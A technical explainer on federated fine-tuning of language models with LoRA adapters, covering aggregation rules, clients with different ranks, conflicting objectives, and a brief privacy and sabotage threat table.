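# Federated fine-tuning with low-rank adapters: privacy and robustness when clients' objectives differ

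## How a model is fine-tuned across private datasets with small adapters

Federated fine-tuning lets several organisations adapt one pretrained model together while each keeps its data on its own machines. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples so that it does a particular job better. Hospitals, banks and drug companies often hold useful examples, but privacy law, contracts or commercial rivalry stop them from pooling their records. Instead, each organisation trains a copy of the model locally and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which merges them and returns the result.

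With large language models, the changes are usually small add-on matrices called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. Adapters made the approach practical, but two harder problems remain. The organisations may want different behaviour from the model they share, and the changes they send can reveal private data or be used to sabotage the model.

Clients cooperate on fine-tuning because each has little data of its own. *FedBiOT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rural hospital with few lung cancer cases on record. A model fine-tuned on those cases alone would probably overfit to those few patients. Some model vendors sell fine-tuning as a service, but customers must upload their training files, which a hospital needs to avoid.

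### One round of federated averaging

A *client* is a party that holds private data and trains locally. The *server* is the party that collects the clients' updates, combines them and sends back the result. The standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg), repeats the same cycle, or *round*, many times:

1. The server sends the current shared parameters, w, to the clients taking part.
2. Each client trains on its own data for a number of steps, starting from w, and ends up with its own version.
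3. Each client uploads its version.
4. The server takes a weighted average of the uploads, and this average becomes the new w.

The weights normally follow the amount of data. If one hospital trains on 3,000 notes and another on 1,000, the first counts for three quarters of the average and the second for one quarter. Formally, the clients are trying to minimise

F(w) = p₁F₁(w) + p₂F₂(w) + … + p_M F_M(w),

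where F₁ is the first client's average loss (its error on its own examples), p₁ is that client's share of all the examples, and M is the number of clients. This is the same quantity that a single trainer would minimise with all the data in one place.

Averaging the clients' results matches central training exactly only if every client takes one gradient step per round, using all its data. The weighted average then equals one gradient step on the pooled data. But each round takes network time, so clients take many steps between uploads. Clients with different data then move towards different solutions, and the average may not work well for any of them. Researchers call this client drift, and it grows with the number of local steps and the differences between datasets.

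### What a LoRA adapter is

A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers. Each matrix W takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list. LoRA leaves W untouched and adds a trainable correction to it, so that the model computes with

W + sBA

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The *factor* A maps the input down to r numbers and the factor B maps these back up to d numbers. The inner dimension r is the *rank*. It limits what the adapter can do, since the correction can change the output in at most r independent directions. The fixed number s sets the strength of the correction, and practitioners usually write it as α/r, with α chosen by hand. The pretrained model, whose weights stay frozen throughout, is the *base model*.

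*Improving LoRA in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual starting point, in which A holds random numbers and B holds zeros. The product BA is then zero, so training begins from exactly the behaviour of the base model. If both factors started at zero, neither could ever change, because each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor. With the usual start, B changes on the first step and A from the second.

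A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with seven or eight billion parameters, holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full matrix. The adapter's size is proportional to its rank.

### Why federated projects chose LoRA

Upload size was the most obvious reason. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model of 8.03 billion parameters. They put rank-16 adapters on all 32 of its layers, which came to 41.9 million trainable numbers. In a run with two sites, sending the full model back and forth would have meant 239 GB of traffic, against 1.25 GB for the adapters. That is a saving of 99.48%. (They also give 98.5% elsewhere, but the parameter counts support the higher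 figure.)

Adapters also reduce the memory needed for training. A computer must store a gradient for every trainable parameter, and common optimisers keep two further running statistics for each. At full precision, these extras would take about 96 GB if all 8 billion parameters were trained, but they take about half a gigabyte for the adapters. LoRA does not shrink the base model, which still has to fit in memory. Wu and colleagues report that loading a 7-billion-parameter model at full precision takes 28 GB. Many projects therefore also compress the frozen weights to four bits each, a combination known as QLoRA. Li and colleagues used it to train their 8-billion-parameter model within a peak of about 14 GB, which a single consumer graphics card can supply.

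Because the base model is frozen, every client holds an identical W. Adapters from two hospitals are therefore corrections to the same matrix, and the server can meaningfully combine them. A client can also remove the adapter to get the original model back. However, every client needs a copy of the base weights, which rules out models that their developers keep closed. In FedBiOT, Wu and colleagues try to avoid this requirement by having the server send clients a compressed version of the model with fewer layers.

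LoRA also suits small datasets. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) argues that full fine-tuning is both resource-intensive and statistically inefficient for an individual client, since a few thousand examples are not enough to estimate billions of parameters.

Fed-MedLoRA, the basic method of Li and colleagues, combines the two ideas. The server and the clients store the same frozen model. In each round, the server sends out a shared A and B, each client trains both on its own clinical notes, and the server averages the returned A and B matrices separately, weighting by dataset size. After the last round, the server adds the product of the averaged factors to the frozen weights. This product differs from the average of the clients' actual changes, a gap known as aggregation mismatch. A second version, Fed-MedLoRA+, also gives more weight to clients whose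 adapters do well on a small validation set that the server holds.

The task was to find medical terms in clinical notes and the relations between them, scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct answers a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. On relations in notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, a model trained at a single site averaged 0.648 and Fed-MedLoRA+ reached 0.860. On medical terms, Fed-MedLoRA+ reached 0.850 and a model trained on the pooled data reached 0.856. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), a benchmark built on the commercial Sherpa.ai platform, also reports that federated training came close to pooled training and beat training at a single institution when the institutions' data differed.

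### Three ways in which clients differ

Clients are rarely as similar as the averaging step assumes. They can differ in their data, their computing resources and what they want the model to do, and a method that addresses one of these differences may not help with the others.

*Flow of Knowledge* (2025) builds a deliberately hard case from medical datasets in different languages, including Chinese. The clients' examples therefore follow different distributions, which is called data heterogeneity. Milder heterogeneity also hurts performance. When Li and colleagues added a third site to their two, the federated model's score for medical terms on MIMIC-III fell from 0.850 to 0.803. The score from training on pooled data also fell, from 0.856 to 0.840, so some of the loss came from the mixture of notes itself. The larger fall in the federated run suggests that averaging made the loss worse.

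Clients may have unequal computing resources. A university hospital may have a rack of data-centre processors and a clinic one ageing workstation. *FedPA-LoRA* (Jeon, Her and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of rank, since the rank determines how much a client must compute and upload. If the hospital trains at rank 16 and the clinic at rank 4, then for a matrix with 4,096 columns, the hospital's A has 16 rows and the clinic's has 4. Because the shapes differ, the server must pad, cut or rebuild the matrices before it can average them.

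Two clients' objectives conflict when a change to the shared model that lowers one client's loss raises the other's. For example, one clinic may train on replies that answer patients' questions about dosage directly, while another trains on replies that refer every such question to a doctor. If g₁ and g₂ are the two clients' gradients and the server takes a small step of size η along −g₁, the second client's loss changes by about −η g₁·g₂. This is an increase when the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, because g₁·g₂ is then negative. More data from either clinic would not help, because each dataset already accurately records what that clinic wants.

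Different tasks do not have to conflict. Li and colleagues tested a case where one site had labels for medical terms and relations while another had labels for terms only. Compared with full labelling everywhere, scores for terms fell by 1.2% to 1.7% and scores for relations by 2.8 to 5.8 points. One set of weights can serve both sites because the instruction in each example specifies the task. Having fewer relation labels probably explains most of the drop.

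### Who might learn or damage something

Keeping the raw data with each client removes the most direct way to access it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other routes remain, including reconstruction of training text from the adapters and memorisation of sensitive text by the model. The risk depends on who the attacker is and what they can access.

| Party | What it has | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
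| Honest-but-curious server | Each client's update in every round | Follow the protocol correctly, but study the updates to infer private records |
| Malicious server | The same, and control over the model it sends out | Alter that model so that the clients' updates expose more |
| Another client | The shared adapter in every round, and its own data | Compare successive versions to infer what the others trained on |
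| Malicious client | The same, and control over its own upload | Submit updates that damage the shared model or steer it |
| User of the finished model | The model's answers, and sometimes its weights | Test whether a given record was in the training data, or coax out memorised text |

One party can fill two of these roles. A server operator might, for example, also run a client, or cooperate with one.

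The choice of defence depends largely on whether the clients trust the server. Sun and colleagues separate two settings for differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any one record or client changes the output only slightly. With a trusted server, clients send their updates without noise and the server adds random noise during aggregation, which protects the clients against people who later see the model. Without a trusted server, each client must add noise before sending anything, and the total amount of noise is usually larger. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, also reduces how much clients need to trust the server.

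### Software and real deployments

Working software for federated LoRA is available. Flower, an open-source framework, has examples that work with PEFT, a widely used library for LoRA and similar methods, and instructions for running them across separate machines. It also hosts *FlowerTune* (2025), a benchmark for federated fine-tuning of language models in several subject areas. FederatedScope-LLM is an earlier package for federated fine-tuning.

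NVIDIA FLARE is aimed more at production. NVIDIA (2026) published a guide to using it to adapt vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) assessed FLARE against the needs of medical consortia and gave it full marks for security, citing its authenticated identities, encrypted connections and logging. It found FLARE weaker on data, because FLARE does not recognise when two hospitals have recorded the same variable under different names, so people have to match the names by hand.

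Nearly all the evidence on federated LoRA comes from simulation. Typically, one research team splits a dataset on its own computers and treats each part as a client. Jeon and colleagues, for example, divided a public collection of sentence pairs among three simulated clients by drawing at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose single parameter controls how unevenly the labels are split. The European research project AI4EOSC, which produced an entry that led FlowerTune's medical ranking, emulated all its clients on one graphics processor. Li and colleagues more realistically used public datasets from different institutions as their sites, and tested the result on real notes from the Yale New Haven Health System. But no hospital in their study trained an adapter behind its own firewall and sent it to another organisation's server, and they list live deployment as future work.

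The imbalance extends beyond LoRA. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 772 papers on federated learning in medicine and found 25 real deployments, or 3.2%. Those 25 generally performed almost as well as training on pooled data. The review attributes the shortage more to infrastructure and organisation than to algorithms.

In the best-documented recent deployment, five drug companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them. Each company trained on 16 high-end processors inside its own environment for nearly a month. Science News covered the partnership in October 2025 in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The fullest account, *A new operational standard for industrial federation*,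 is by Apheris, the vendor that ran the project using NVIDIA FLARE.

Much of the work described there would not arise in a simulation. The companies first had to agree on a common data format, quality thresholds and a rule for splitting off test data, without seeing one another's files. Engineers found a memory leak that would eventually have crashed the server. Every round waited for the slowest participant, so a 24-second delay per round at one company would have added 40 minutes over 100 rounds.

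In *AlphaFold is running out of data*, the vendor Apheris reports improvements on 1,056 structures kept out of training. The share of high-quality predictions of the interface between protein and drug molecule rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share of correctly placed molecules rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The jointly trained model also beat every model that a single partner had fine-tuned alone, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*.

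The project is indirect evidence about adapters. OpenFold3 is not a language model, and Apheris does not mention LoRA. Each company's update was about 2 GB per round, roughly twelve times the size of the adapter that Li and colleagues sent for an 8-billion-parameter model. That size looks more like an exchange of full weights than of adapters.

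## Combining the clients' adapters

Averaging the clients' A and B matrices separately, the obvious way to combine adapters, produces the aggregation mismatch. Methods that try to correct it differ mainly in how much data they send and in the starting point they give each client for the next round.

### Averaging factors and averaging changes

Suppose two clients hold shares p₁ and p₂ of the data. The average of their changes, known as product averaging, is

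p₁B₁A₁ + p₂B₂A₂.

Factor averaging gives instead

(p₁B₁ + p₂B₂)(p₁A₁ + p₂A₂) = p₁²B₁A₁ + p₂²B₂A₂ + p₁p₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The mismatch arises because each client's own change is now multiplied by the square of its proper weight, and because two cross terms appear. One of these, B₁A₂, is the product of the first client's B and the second client's A. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls such products "chimeric" because no client trained the two halves together.

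With K equal clients, the expansion contains K² products, only K of which belong to a single client. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *FLoRA*, conclude that the cross terms swamp the real update as more clients join. That is too strong if clients start each round from the same factors, as they do in standard federated averaging. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, write each client's factors as the shared starting point plus a local change, then expand both the average of the clients' products and the product of their averaged factors. The two differ only in terms that multiply a change in B by a change in A. The cross terms consist mostly of the shared adapter, which every client already had.

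For two clients with equal data, a little algebra gives the mismatch in one line:

average of the changes − factor average = ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

The mismatch is zero if the clients finish the round with the same A or the same B. It is small after a few local steps and tends to grow as the clients take more steps or as their data differ more.

### Two examples to check by hand

Suppose a layer has a 2-by-2 weight matrix and rank-1 adapters. Then B is a column of two numbers and A is a row of two numbers. Semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

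In the first example, one client finishes with B₁ = (1, 0) and A₁ = (1, 0), and the other with B₂ = (0, 1) and A₂ = (0, 1). Their changes are [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1], which average to [½ 0; 0 ½]. Factor averaging gives B = (½, ½) and A = (½, ½), whose product is [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼]. The true average maps (1, 0) to (½, 0), but the factor-averaged adapter maps it to (¼, ¼), mixing two coordinates that both clients' changes keep separate.

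No rank-1 adapter could have done better, however. Half the identity has rank 2, so only an adapter of rank 2 or higher can represent it exactly. The closest rank-1 matrices have an error of ½ (the square root of the summed squared errors), and the matrix of quarters has the same error.

In the second example, the first client is the same, but the other finishes with B₂ = (−1, 0) and A₂ = (−1, 0). The minus signs cancel in the product, so both clients made the same change, [1 0; 0 0], which a rank-1 adapter can represent. But the averages of B and A are both (0, 0), so the server ends up with no change.

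This happens because the same product can be factored in many ways. For any invertible r-by-r matrix Q, the pair BQ and Q⁻¹A has the same product as B and A, and the sign flip is the case Q = −1. Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, regard this as a more basic defect than the inexact average, because the server's result depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Their method finds the directions that the clients' changes have in common and averages the changes in those coordinates. The average is exact if the server's rank is large enough to cover every client's directions.

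Clients that begin each round from the same factors are unlikely to end it with opposite signs, but smaller disagreements can build up in the same way. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version in *FedRot-LoRA*, where each client applied a random rotation to its factors before upload, leaving its own weight update unchanged. After factor averaging, the model scored 31.8% on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, compared with about a third for random guessing.

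### Keeping the adapter at its original size

The simplest approach is to accept the mismatch, as FedIT (federated instruction tuning) and the basic Fed-MedLoRA do. Each client sends one adapter and receives one back, the server only adds and scales, and the clients resume training from the averaged pair.

In FedRot-LoRA, each client rotates its factors before uploading them. It replaces B with BR and A with RᵀA, where R is a rotation of the r inner dimensions. Rᵀ undoes R, so the client's update BA stays the same. In one round the client chooses the R that brings its A closest to the previous round's shared A, and in the next round it does the same for B. A closed formula gives the best rotation from an r-by-r matrix, so the extra computation is small, and the amount of communication is the same as in FedIT. Clients can also rotate only part of the way, which helped because the shared factors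 are an unreliable guide early in training.

Across five tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English sentence understanding that includes MNLI, the mismatch fell to between a ninth and a twenty-seventh of FedIT's. The method allows rotations but not reflections. At rank 1 the only rotation is multiplication by 1, so the method could not undo the sign flip in the second example. At any even rank, flipping every sign is a rotation, so the method could undo it.

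In FlexLoRA, the server multiplies out each client's BA, averages the products, and compresses the average back to rank r with a singular value decomposition (SVD). An SVD writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered by size, and the server keeps the r largest. No rank-r matrix is closer to the average than the result. This recovers the shared change exactly in the sign-flip example, but in the first example the two pieces are the same size and the server must drop one, which can erase one client's contribution.

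*Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) uses this rule to adapt a medical image-and-text model. The paper notes that the average of N changes of rank r can have rank up to Nr, so the compressed result is an approximation. The rule also adds work for the server, which must build and decompose a full-size matrix for every adapted layer. Jeon and colleagues avoid building the full matrix by decomposing a small core matrix whose side length is the sum of the clients' ranks. With ten clients at rank 16, the core is 160 by 160, while the full matrix is 4,096 by 4,096.

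### Sending enough to keep the exact average

FLoRA places the clients' B matrices side by side and their A matrices on top of one another. When the server multiplies the two stacks, each column of B is multiplied only by the row of A from the same client, so the result contains no cross terms. FLoRA scales only the A blocks by the clients' data shares, since scaling the B blocks too would square the shares. In the first example, the stacked B is the identity and the stacked A is half the identity, so their product is the correct average, at rank 2.

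The rank of the stacked adapter is the sum of the clients' ranks, so the download grows with each client. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and clients at rank 16, the stack from 128 clients contains as many numbers as the full matrix. Clients cannot keep training an adapter of that size, so they merge the product of the stacked factors into their copy of the base model and start each round with a new adapter, losing the factors they had tuned.

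Wang and colleagues consider the extra traffic negligible, because training takes few rounds and every client must download the whole base model anyway. In *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the traffic on Llama-3.1-8B with ten clients per round. FLoRA moved 580 MB per client per round, and FlexLoRA moved 109 MB.

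*Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma, 2024) introduces FedEx-LoRA. The server averages the factors as FedIT does, computes the mismatch as a separate matrix called the residual, and sends both to the clients. The clients add the residual to W and continue training the averaged factors. In the first example the residual is [¼ −¼; −¼ ¼], and adding it to the matrix of quarters gives half the identity.

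The residual's rank can reach the number of clients times r, so the download again grows with the number of clients. The server can truncate the residual with an SVD to cap the download size, but the result is then no longer exact. The base model's weights also change every round instead of staying frozen. In the sign-flip example, the residual would carry the whole shared change and the model would be correct, but both averaged factors would be zero, so the adapter could not learn anything further.

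Singhal and colleagues compared the rules on eight common-sense question sets, using Llama-3.2 3B, three clients and rank 32. FedEx-LoRA averaged 85.99%, FedIT 83.57%, and a model trained on the pooled data 86.37%. Each client made one full pass through its data, and the server combined the adapters once. This test favours exact rules because a single long round gives the factors the most time to drift apart.

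### Changing only one factor at a time

If every client holds the same A and trains only B, the average of B₁A and B₂A equals the averaged B times A, so averaging the factors separately introduces no mismatch. FFA-LoRA freezes A permanently for this reason. RoLoRA, introduced by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA*, has all clients train B in one round and A in the next. Every average is exact, and the traffic is half of FedIT's because clients send only one factor each round.

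The drawback of alternation is that half of the adapter is frozen in each round. Chen and colleagues prove that in a simplified case, linear regression with rank-1 adapters, RoLoRA still converges exponentially fast to the best shared solution, while keeping A frozen limits how good the result can be. An earlier RoLoRA paper, *Robust Federated Finetuning of Foundation Models via Alternating Minimization of LoRA* (2024), found that FedIT-style averaging, FFA-LoRA and RoLoRA reached similar accuracy when the adapters had many parameters. With fewer parameters, RoLoRA was more accurate than FFA-LoRA. Alternation can be unstable, though. In the MNLI tests by Zhang, Kim and colleagues, RoLoRA at rank 16 averaged 72.2% with a standard deviation of 21.5 points over three runs, so at least one run probably failed badly.

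CFLoRA, published in September 2026, trains parts of both A and B in each round. An adapter of rank r consists of r pairs, each made of one column of B and the matching row of A. For each pair, the server randomly chooses whether clients train the column or the row, and all clients follow the same choice. Because the other member of each pair is frozen, averaging the clients' updates gives the exact average of their adapters. Clients upload only the half of the adapter they trained, but download all of it.

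Ma and colleagues compared CFLoRA with FedIT on six GLUE test sets, using RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and 25 clients, ten of which trained in each round. CFLoRA averaged 79.73% and FedIT 76.69%. The best setting let clients change the column nine times out of ten. Always changing the column, which amounts to freezing A, gave 75.34%.

*Fed-SB* (Singhal, Ponkshe and colleagues, 2025) freezes both outer matrices, B and A, and trains only an r-by-r matrix R between them, so that the change is BRA. All clients share the same B and A, so averaging R averages their changes exactly. The amount each client sends per matrix depends only on the rank. Fed-SB usually runs at two to four times LoRA's rank, but even at rank 64 it sends 4,096 numbers per matrix, compared with 131,072 for a rank-16 LoRA adapter.

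However, every change must lie within the directions that B and A fix at the start. Singhal and colleagues argue that a careful initialisation makes these directions match the path of full fine-tuning. A client that needed another direction to fit its data could not add it later.

### Where each client restarts

When the server combines adapters, exactness matters, but so does the distance between the returned factors and the ones each client just trained. Two pairs of factors with the same product can train differently. If A doubles and B halves, the model is unchanged, but the gradient of B doubles and a plain gradient step on B moves the model four times as far.

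Jeon and colleagues measured aggregation mismatch and restart distance on one weight matrix in the first layer of RoBERTa-Large, with three clients training rank-4 adapters on unevenly split MNLI data. FedIT had the largest aggregation mismatch, followed by FedRot-LoRA and then FlexLoRA. The order was reversed for restart distance, with FedIT's clients resuming closest to their own factors and FlexLoRA's furthest away. The factors an SVD produces can be quite unlike those any client uploaded, even when their product is close to the average.

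Their own method, FedPA-LoRA (August 2026), never overwrites a client's factors. Each client keeps its A and B from one round to the next. The server averages the products and compresses the result with an SVD, then sends it out only as a reference. Each client's loss includes a penalty,

(λ/2) ‖BA − B_g A_g‖²,

where B_g and A_g are the reference factors and λ sets how strongly the client must stay near them. In the same measurement, FedPA-LoRA had the lowest mismatch of the four methods, and its restart distance was zero by construction. Clients must store their factors between rounds, which is easier for ten hospitals than for thousands of phones that each join rarely.

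The table gives the traffic for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, with ten clients in the round.

| Method | Numbers each client uploads | Numbers each client downloads | Does the server's result equal the average change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT | 131,072 | 131,072 | No |
| FedRot-LoRA | 131,072 | 131,072 | No, but closer |
| FlexLoRA | 131,072 | 131,072 | Closest possible at rank 16 |
| FedPA-LoRA | 131,072 | 131,072 | Closest possible at rank 16 |
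| FLoRA | 131,072 | 1,310,720 | Yes |
| FedEx-LoRA | 131,072 | Up to 1,441,792 | Yes |
| RoLoRA | 65,536 | 65,536 | Yes |
| CFLoRA | 65,536 | 131,072 | Yes |
| Fed-SB | 256 | 256 | Yes |

On five GLUE tasks with ten clients and rank 4, FedPA-LoRA averaged 91.5%. RoLoRA was the next best method tested at 86.6%, and FedIT scored 85.2%. Part of this lead comes from each client keeping a private classifier head, the last layer of the model, which produces the label. In a separate MNLI test with three clients, FedPA-LoRA scored 90.6% with private heads and 87.1% without them, while FedIT scored 86.9% either way. The gain on this task therefore came from combining private heads with preserved factors, and little of it would remain in a single model shared by all clients. Jeon and colleagues also report that FedPA-LoRA ranked first on two generation tasks without such heads, scoring 46.7% on the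 maths problems of GSM8K and 41.2% on the programming problems of HumanEval.

### How much the mismatch matters in practice

Exact averaging has performed worse in experiments than the algebra suggests. In the GLUE comparison by Ma and colleagues, FedIT scored 76.69%, slightly ahead of three exact rules: FLoRA (76.01%), AS-LoRA, which picks the factor to train separately for each layer (75.56%), and RoLoRA (75.52%). Scores on single tasks varied by up to about three points between runs, so the four are nearly tied. Removing the mismatch did not make up for freezing a factor or restarting from a new adapter each round. CFLoRA, which is also exact but trains parts of both factors in every round, did better than all four.

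Published gains over FedIT also depend heavily on how well a team tuned FedIT. On MNLI with RoBERTa-Large, 50 clients and rank 4, Zhang, Kim and colleagues reported 67.3% for FedIT and 85.9% for FedRot-LoRA, a gap of almost 19 points. Jeon and colleagues used the same task, model, number of clients, rank and degree of data skew, but reported 87.7% for FedIT and 87.8% for FedRot-LoRA. If a well-tuned FedIT reaches 87.7%, most of the gap in the first paper reflects training settings rather than the aggregation rule.

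A project with similar clients, equal ranks and short rounds has little reason to start with anything more complex than factor averaging. The case for other aggregation rules is stronger when rounds are long, and stronger still when the clients cannot all train at the same rank.

### Clients with different ranks

In this example, the hospital again uses rank 16 and the clinic rank 4, but they now have equal amounts of data. HetLoRA fills the clinic's missing rows of A and columns of B with zeros so that the server can average the two clients' factors. The original method also prunes ranks and weights the clients unequally, but plain padding is enough to show the problem. Only the hospital has learned anything in dimensions 5 to 16. Averaging with zeros halves both its A rows and its B columns there, so their product is a quarter of what the hospital learned. Averaging the clients' weight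 changes BA instead would have kept half. The server then cuts the shared adapter back to rank 4 for the clinic, which starts the next round without dimensions 5 to 16.

*PreLort* (Waseem, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) averages each block of dimensions only over the clients that trained it. It also makes each high-rank client train with its adapter cut to every smaller rank in use, so that the first few dimensions work without the rest. This requires extra passes through the model at each step. TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), tuned on the Dolly instruction set, scored 33.9% on questions from the MMLU knowledge test with PreLort, 29.9% with HetLoRA and 29.1% with plain padding. Averaging by block without the extra training gave only 29.6%.

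Averaging the products does not solve the problem either. Wu, Hu and colleagues found that when clients have different ranks, FlexLoRA gradually stops using the dimensions beyond the lowest rank in the group, which they call rank collapse. The global adapter nominally keeps its full rank, but nearly all of its energy (the sum of the squared sizes of its rank-1 pieces) is in the dimensions that every client can train.

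The values shrink because the server divides by the number of participating clients, including those that can't train a given dimension. If ten clients take part and eight can train the dimension, the server adds up eight contributions and divides by ten. The two low-rank clients never received that dimension, but they are averaged in as if they had sent zeros. The next round starts from the shrunken values and shrinks them again.

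Wu, Hu and colleagues tested equal proportions of clients at ranks 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64, so 80% of clients can train dimensions 9 to 16. If every client took part and local training left all sizes unchanged, the energy in those dimensions would fall to 0.8² = 64% of its previous value each round, leaving about 1% after ten rounds. Dimensions 49 to 64, which only a fifth of the clients can train, would lose energy much faster.

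The loss in a single round follows exactly from the formula for the average. The proof that this loss compounds geometrically assumes that the SVD keeps the same directions in the same order from round to round, which may not hold in real training. A strong enough local signal can also offset the shrinkage. On CIFAR-100, an image-classification dataset, the measured energy in the higher dimensions collapsed.

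The remedy, raFLoRA, averages each block of dimensions over only the clients that trained it, and leaves a block unchanged if nobody trained it in that round. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 84.0% to 86.6%. The gains on language tasks were smaller. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B went from 58.4% to 59.1%. When 70% of the clients had the lowest rank, raFLoRA did no better than FlexLoRA. When only one client trains a block, the values come from that client alone, so the top dimensions may reflect very little data.

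CFLoRA avoids the shrinkage by having the server average the changes each client made to the values it received, instead of the values themselves. A client that skipped a dimension contributes no change to it, and the dimension keeps its current value. In tests by Ma and colleagues, CFLoRA scored 79.57% with mixed ranks, almost the same as with equal ranks, while FedIT fell from 76.69% with equal ranks to 67.20% with mixed ranks.

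Fed-PLoRA, from Zhang, Hu and Xu's *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026), gives every client the whole shared adapter but has weaker clients train only part of it. It splits an adapter of rank R into R column-and-row pairs. A client that can only train at rank 4 picks four pairs at random and adds the products of the others to its frozen weights for that round, so it starts from the complete shared model. It uploads only the pairs it trained but always downloads all R. The server averages each pair over the clients that trained it, but it averages the columns and rows separately, so some mismatch remains between the result and the average of the clients' products.

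Choosing the pairs at random matters because a fixed choice would leave some untrained. Zhang, Hu and Xu also tried discarding the unselected pairs instead of merging them into the frozen weights, which lowered accuracy.

Using BERT-base, a small language model, on evenly split GLUE data, they report average scores of 79.9% for Fed-PLoRA, 73.6% for HetLoRA and 65.3% for FlexLoRA. FedIT reached 81.1% with every client at the full rank of 16, so including weaker clients lowered Fed-PLoRA's score only slightly. FLoRA averaged 47.8%, which they attribute to its fresh adapters. On another dataset, FLoRA scored the same as the untuned model in all three runs. That looks more like a failure to train in this setup than a fair measure of the method, since FLoRA was competitive in tests by Ma and colleagues and by Waseem and colleagues.

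Jeon and colleagues obtained a different order with RoBERTa-Large, skewed data and 20 clients in three resource groups. FedPA-LoRA, with private classifier heads, had the highest average at 92.3%, followed by HetLoRA at 85.4%, Fed-PLoRA at 77.6% and FlexLoRA at 76.2%. In tests by Wu, Hu and colleagues, FlexLoRA instead beat HetLoRA on every language task. The choice of model, the skew of the data and the share of weak clients can each change the ranking, and in all of these papers the method the paper proposed had the best average result.

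## When one shared adapter must serve conflicting objectives

An exact average of the clients' changes can still be a bad result for some of them. Federated averaging minimises the weighted average of the clients' losses, which can be low even when a small client's loss is high.

### What the weighted average hides

Suppose the shared model has a single trainable number w, which starts at 0. The first client's loss is (w − 1)²/2 and the second's is (w + 1)²/2, so the first does best at w = 1 and the second at w = −1. The first client holds three quarters of the data, so the server minimises

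F(w) = ¾ · (w − 1)²/2 + ¼ · (w + 1)²/2.

The slope of F is w − ½, so the minimum is at w = 0.5, where the first client's loss is 0.125 and the second's is 1.125. The average loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375, but the second client's loss has more than doubled, so that client would have done better to keep the base model.

The outcome follows from the weights, not from a failure in the optimisation. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020) point out in *FedMGDA+* that someone has to choose these weights before training, without knowing whether they will produce the intended compromise. Weighting by data size treats every example equally, whereas weighting the two clients equally would give w = 0 and a loss of 0.5 for each.

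Another option is to minimise the loss of whichever client is worst off, as agnostic federated learning (AFL) does. This also gives w = 0 here, but a dishonest client can exploit it. If the second client adds 1 to the loss it reports, w moves to −0.5, where that client's true loss is 0.125 and the first client's is 1.125. Hu and colleagues tested this on Adult, a census dataset, with one client inflating its reported loss, and AFL's accuracy dropped almost to that of a model trained only on the cheating client's data.

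A model is Pareto optimal if no other model lowers one client's loss without raising another's. In the example, every w from −1 to 1 is Pareto optimal, but w = 2 is not, because moving to w = 1 lowers both clients' losses. *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry, 2025) explains that the best achievable losses are usually unknown in practice, so researchers often compare models by Pareto dominance instead. One model dominates another if it is at least as good for every client and better for at least one. Neither concept determines which of the many Pareto-optimal models the clients should choose.

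### When gradients conflict

Two clients' gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. In the example, the gradients are w − 1 and w + 1, so their product is negative when w is between −1 and 1. With one parameter, conflicting gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and any gain for one client is a loss for the other.

With more parameters, a single step can still help both clients even when their gradients conflict. Suppose the gradients are g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 2), whose inner product is −3. The server takes their weighted average d and makes a small step along −d. A client's loss falls if its gradient has a positive inner product with d and rises if the product is negative. Equal weights give d = (1, 1) and products of 3 and 1, so both losses fall. Weights of ¾ and ¼ give d = (2, 0.5) and products of 6 and −1, so the second client's loss rises.

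The gradients are the same in both cases, so whether the combined update harms the second client depends only on the weights. *CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) therefore defines conflict as a negative inner product between a client's update and the combined update, rather than between two clients' updates.

### Drift over several local steps

Conflicting objectives would be a problem even if clients sent an exact gradient after every step. Client drift is an additional error caused by taking many steps between uploads. Suppose the second client's loss is made three times as steep, 3(w + 1)²/2, while the weights stay at ¾ and ¼. The weighted average loss then has its minimum at w = 0, and a server that averages after every step converges to that point.

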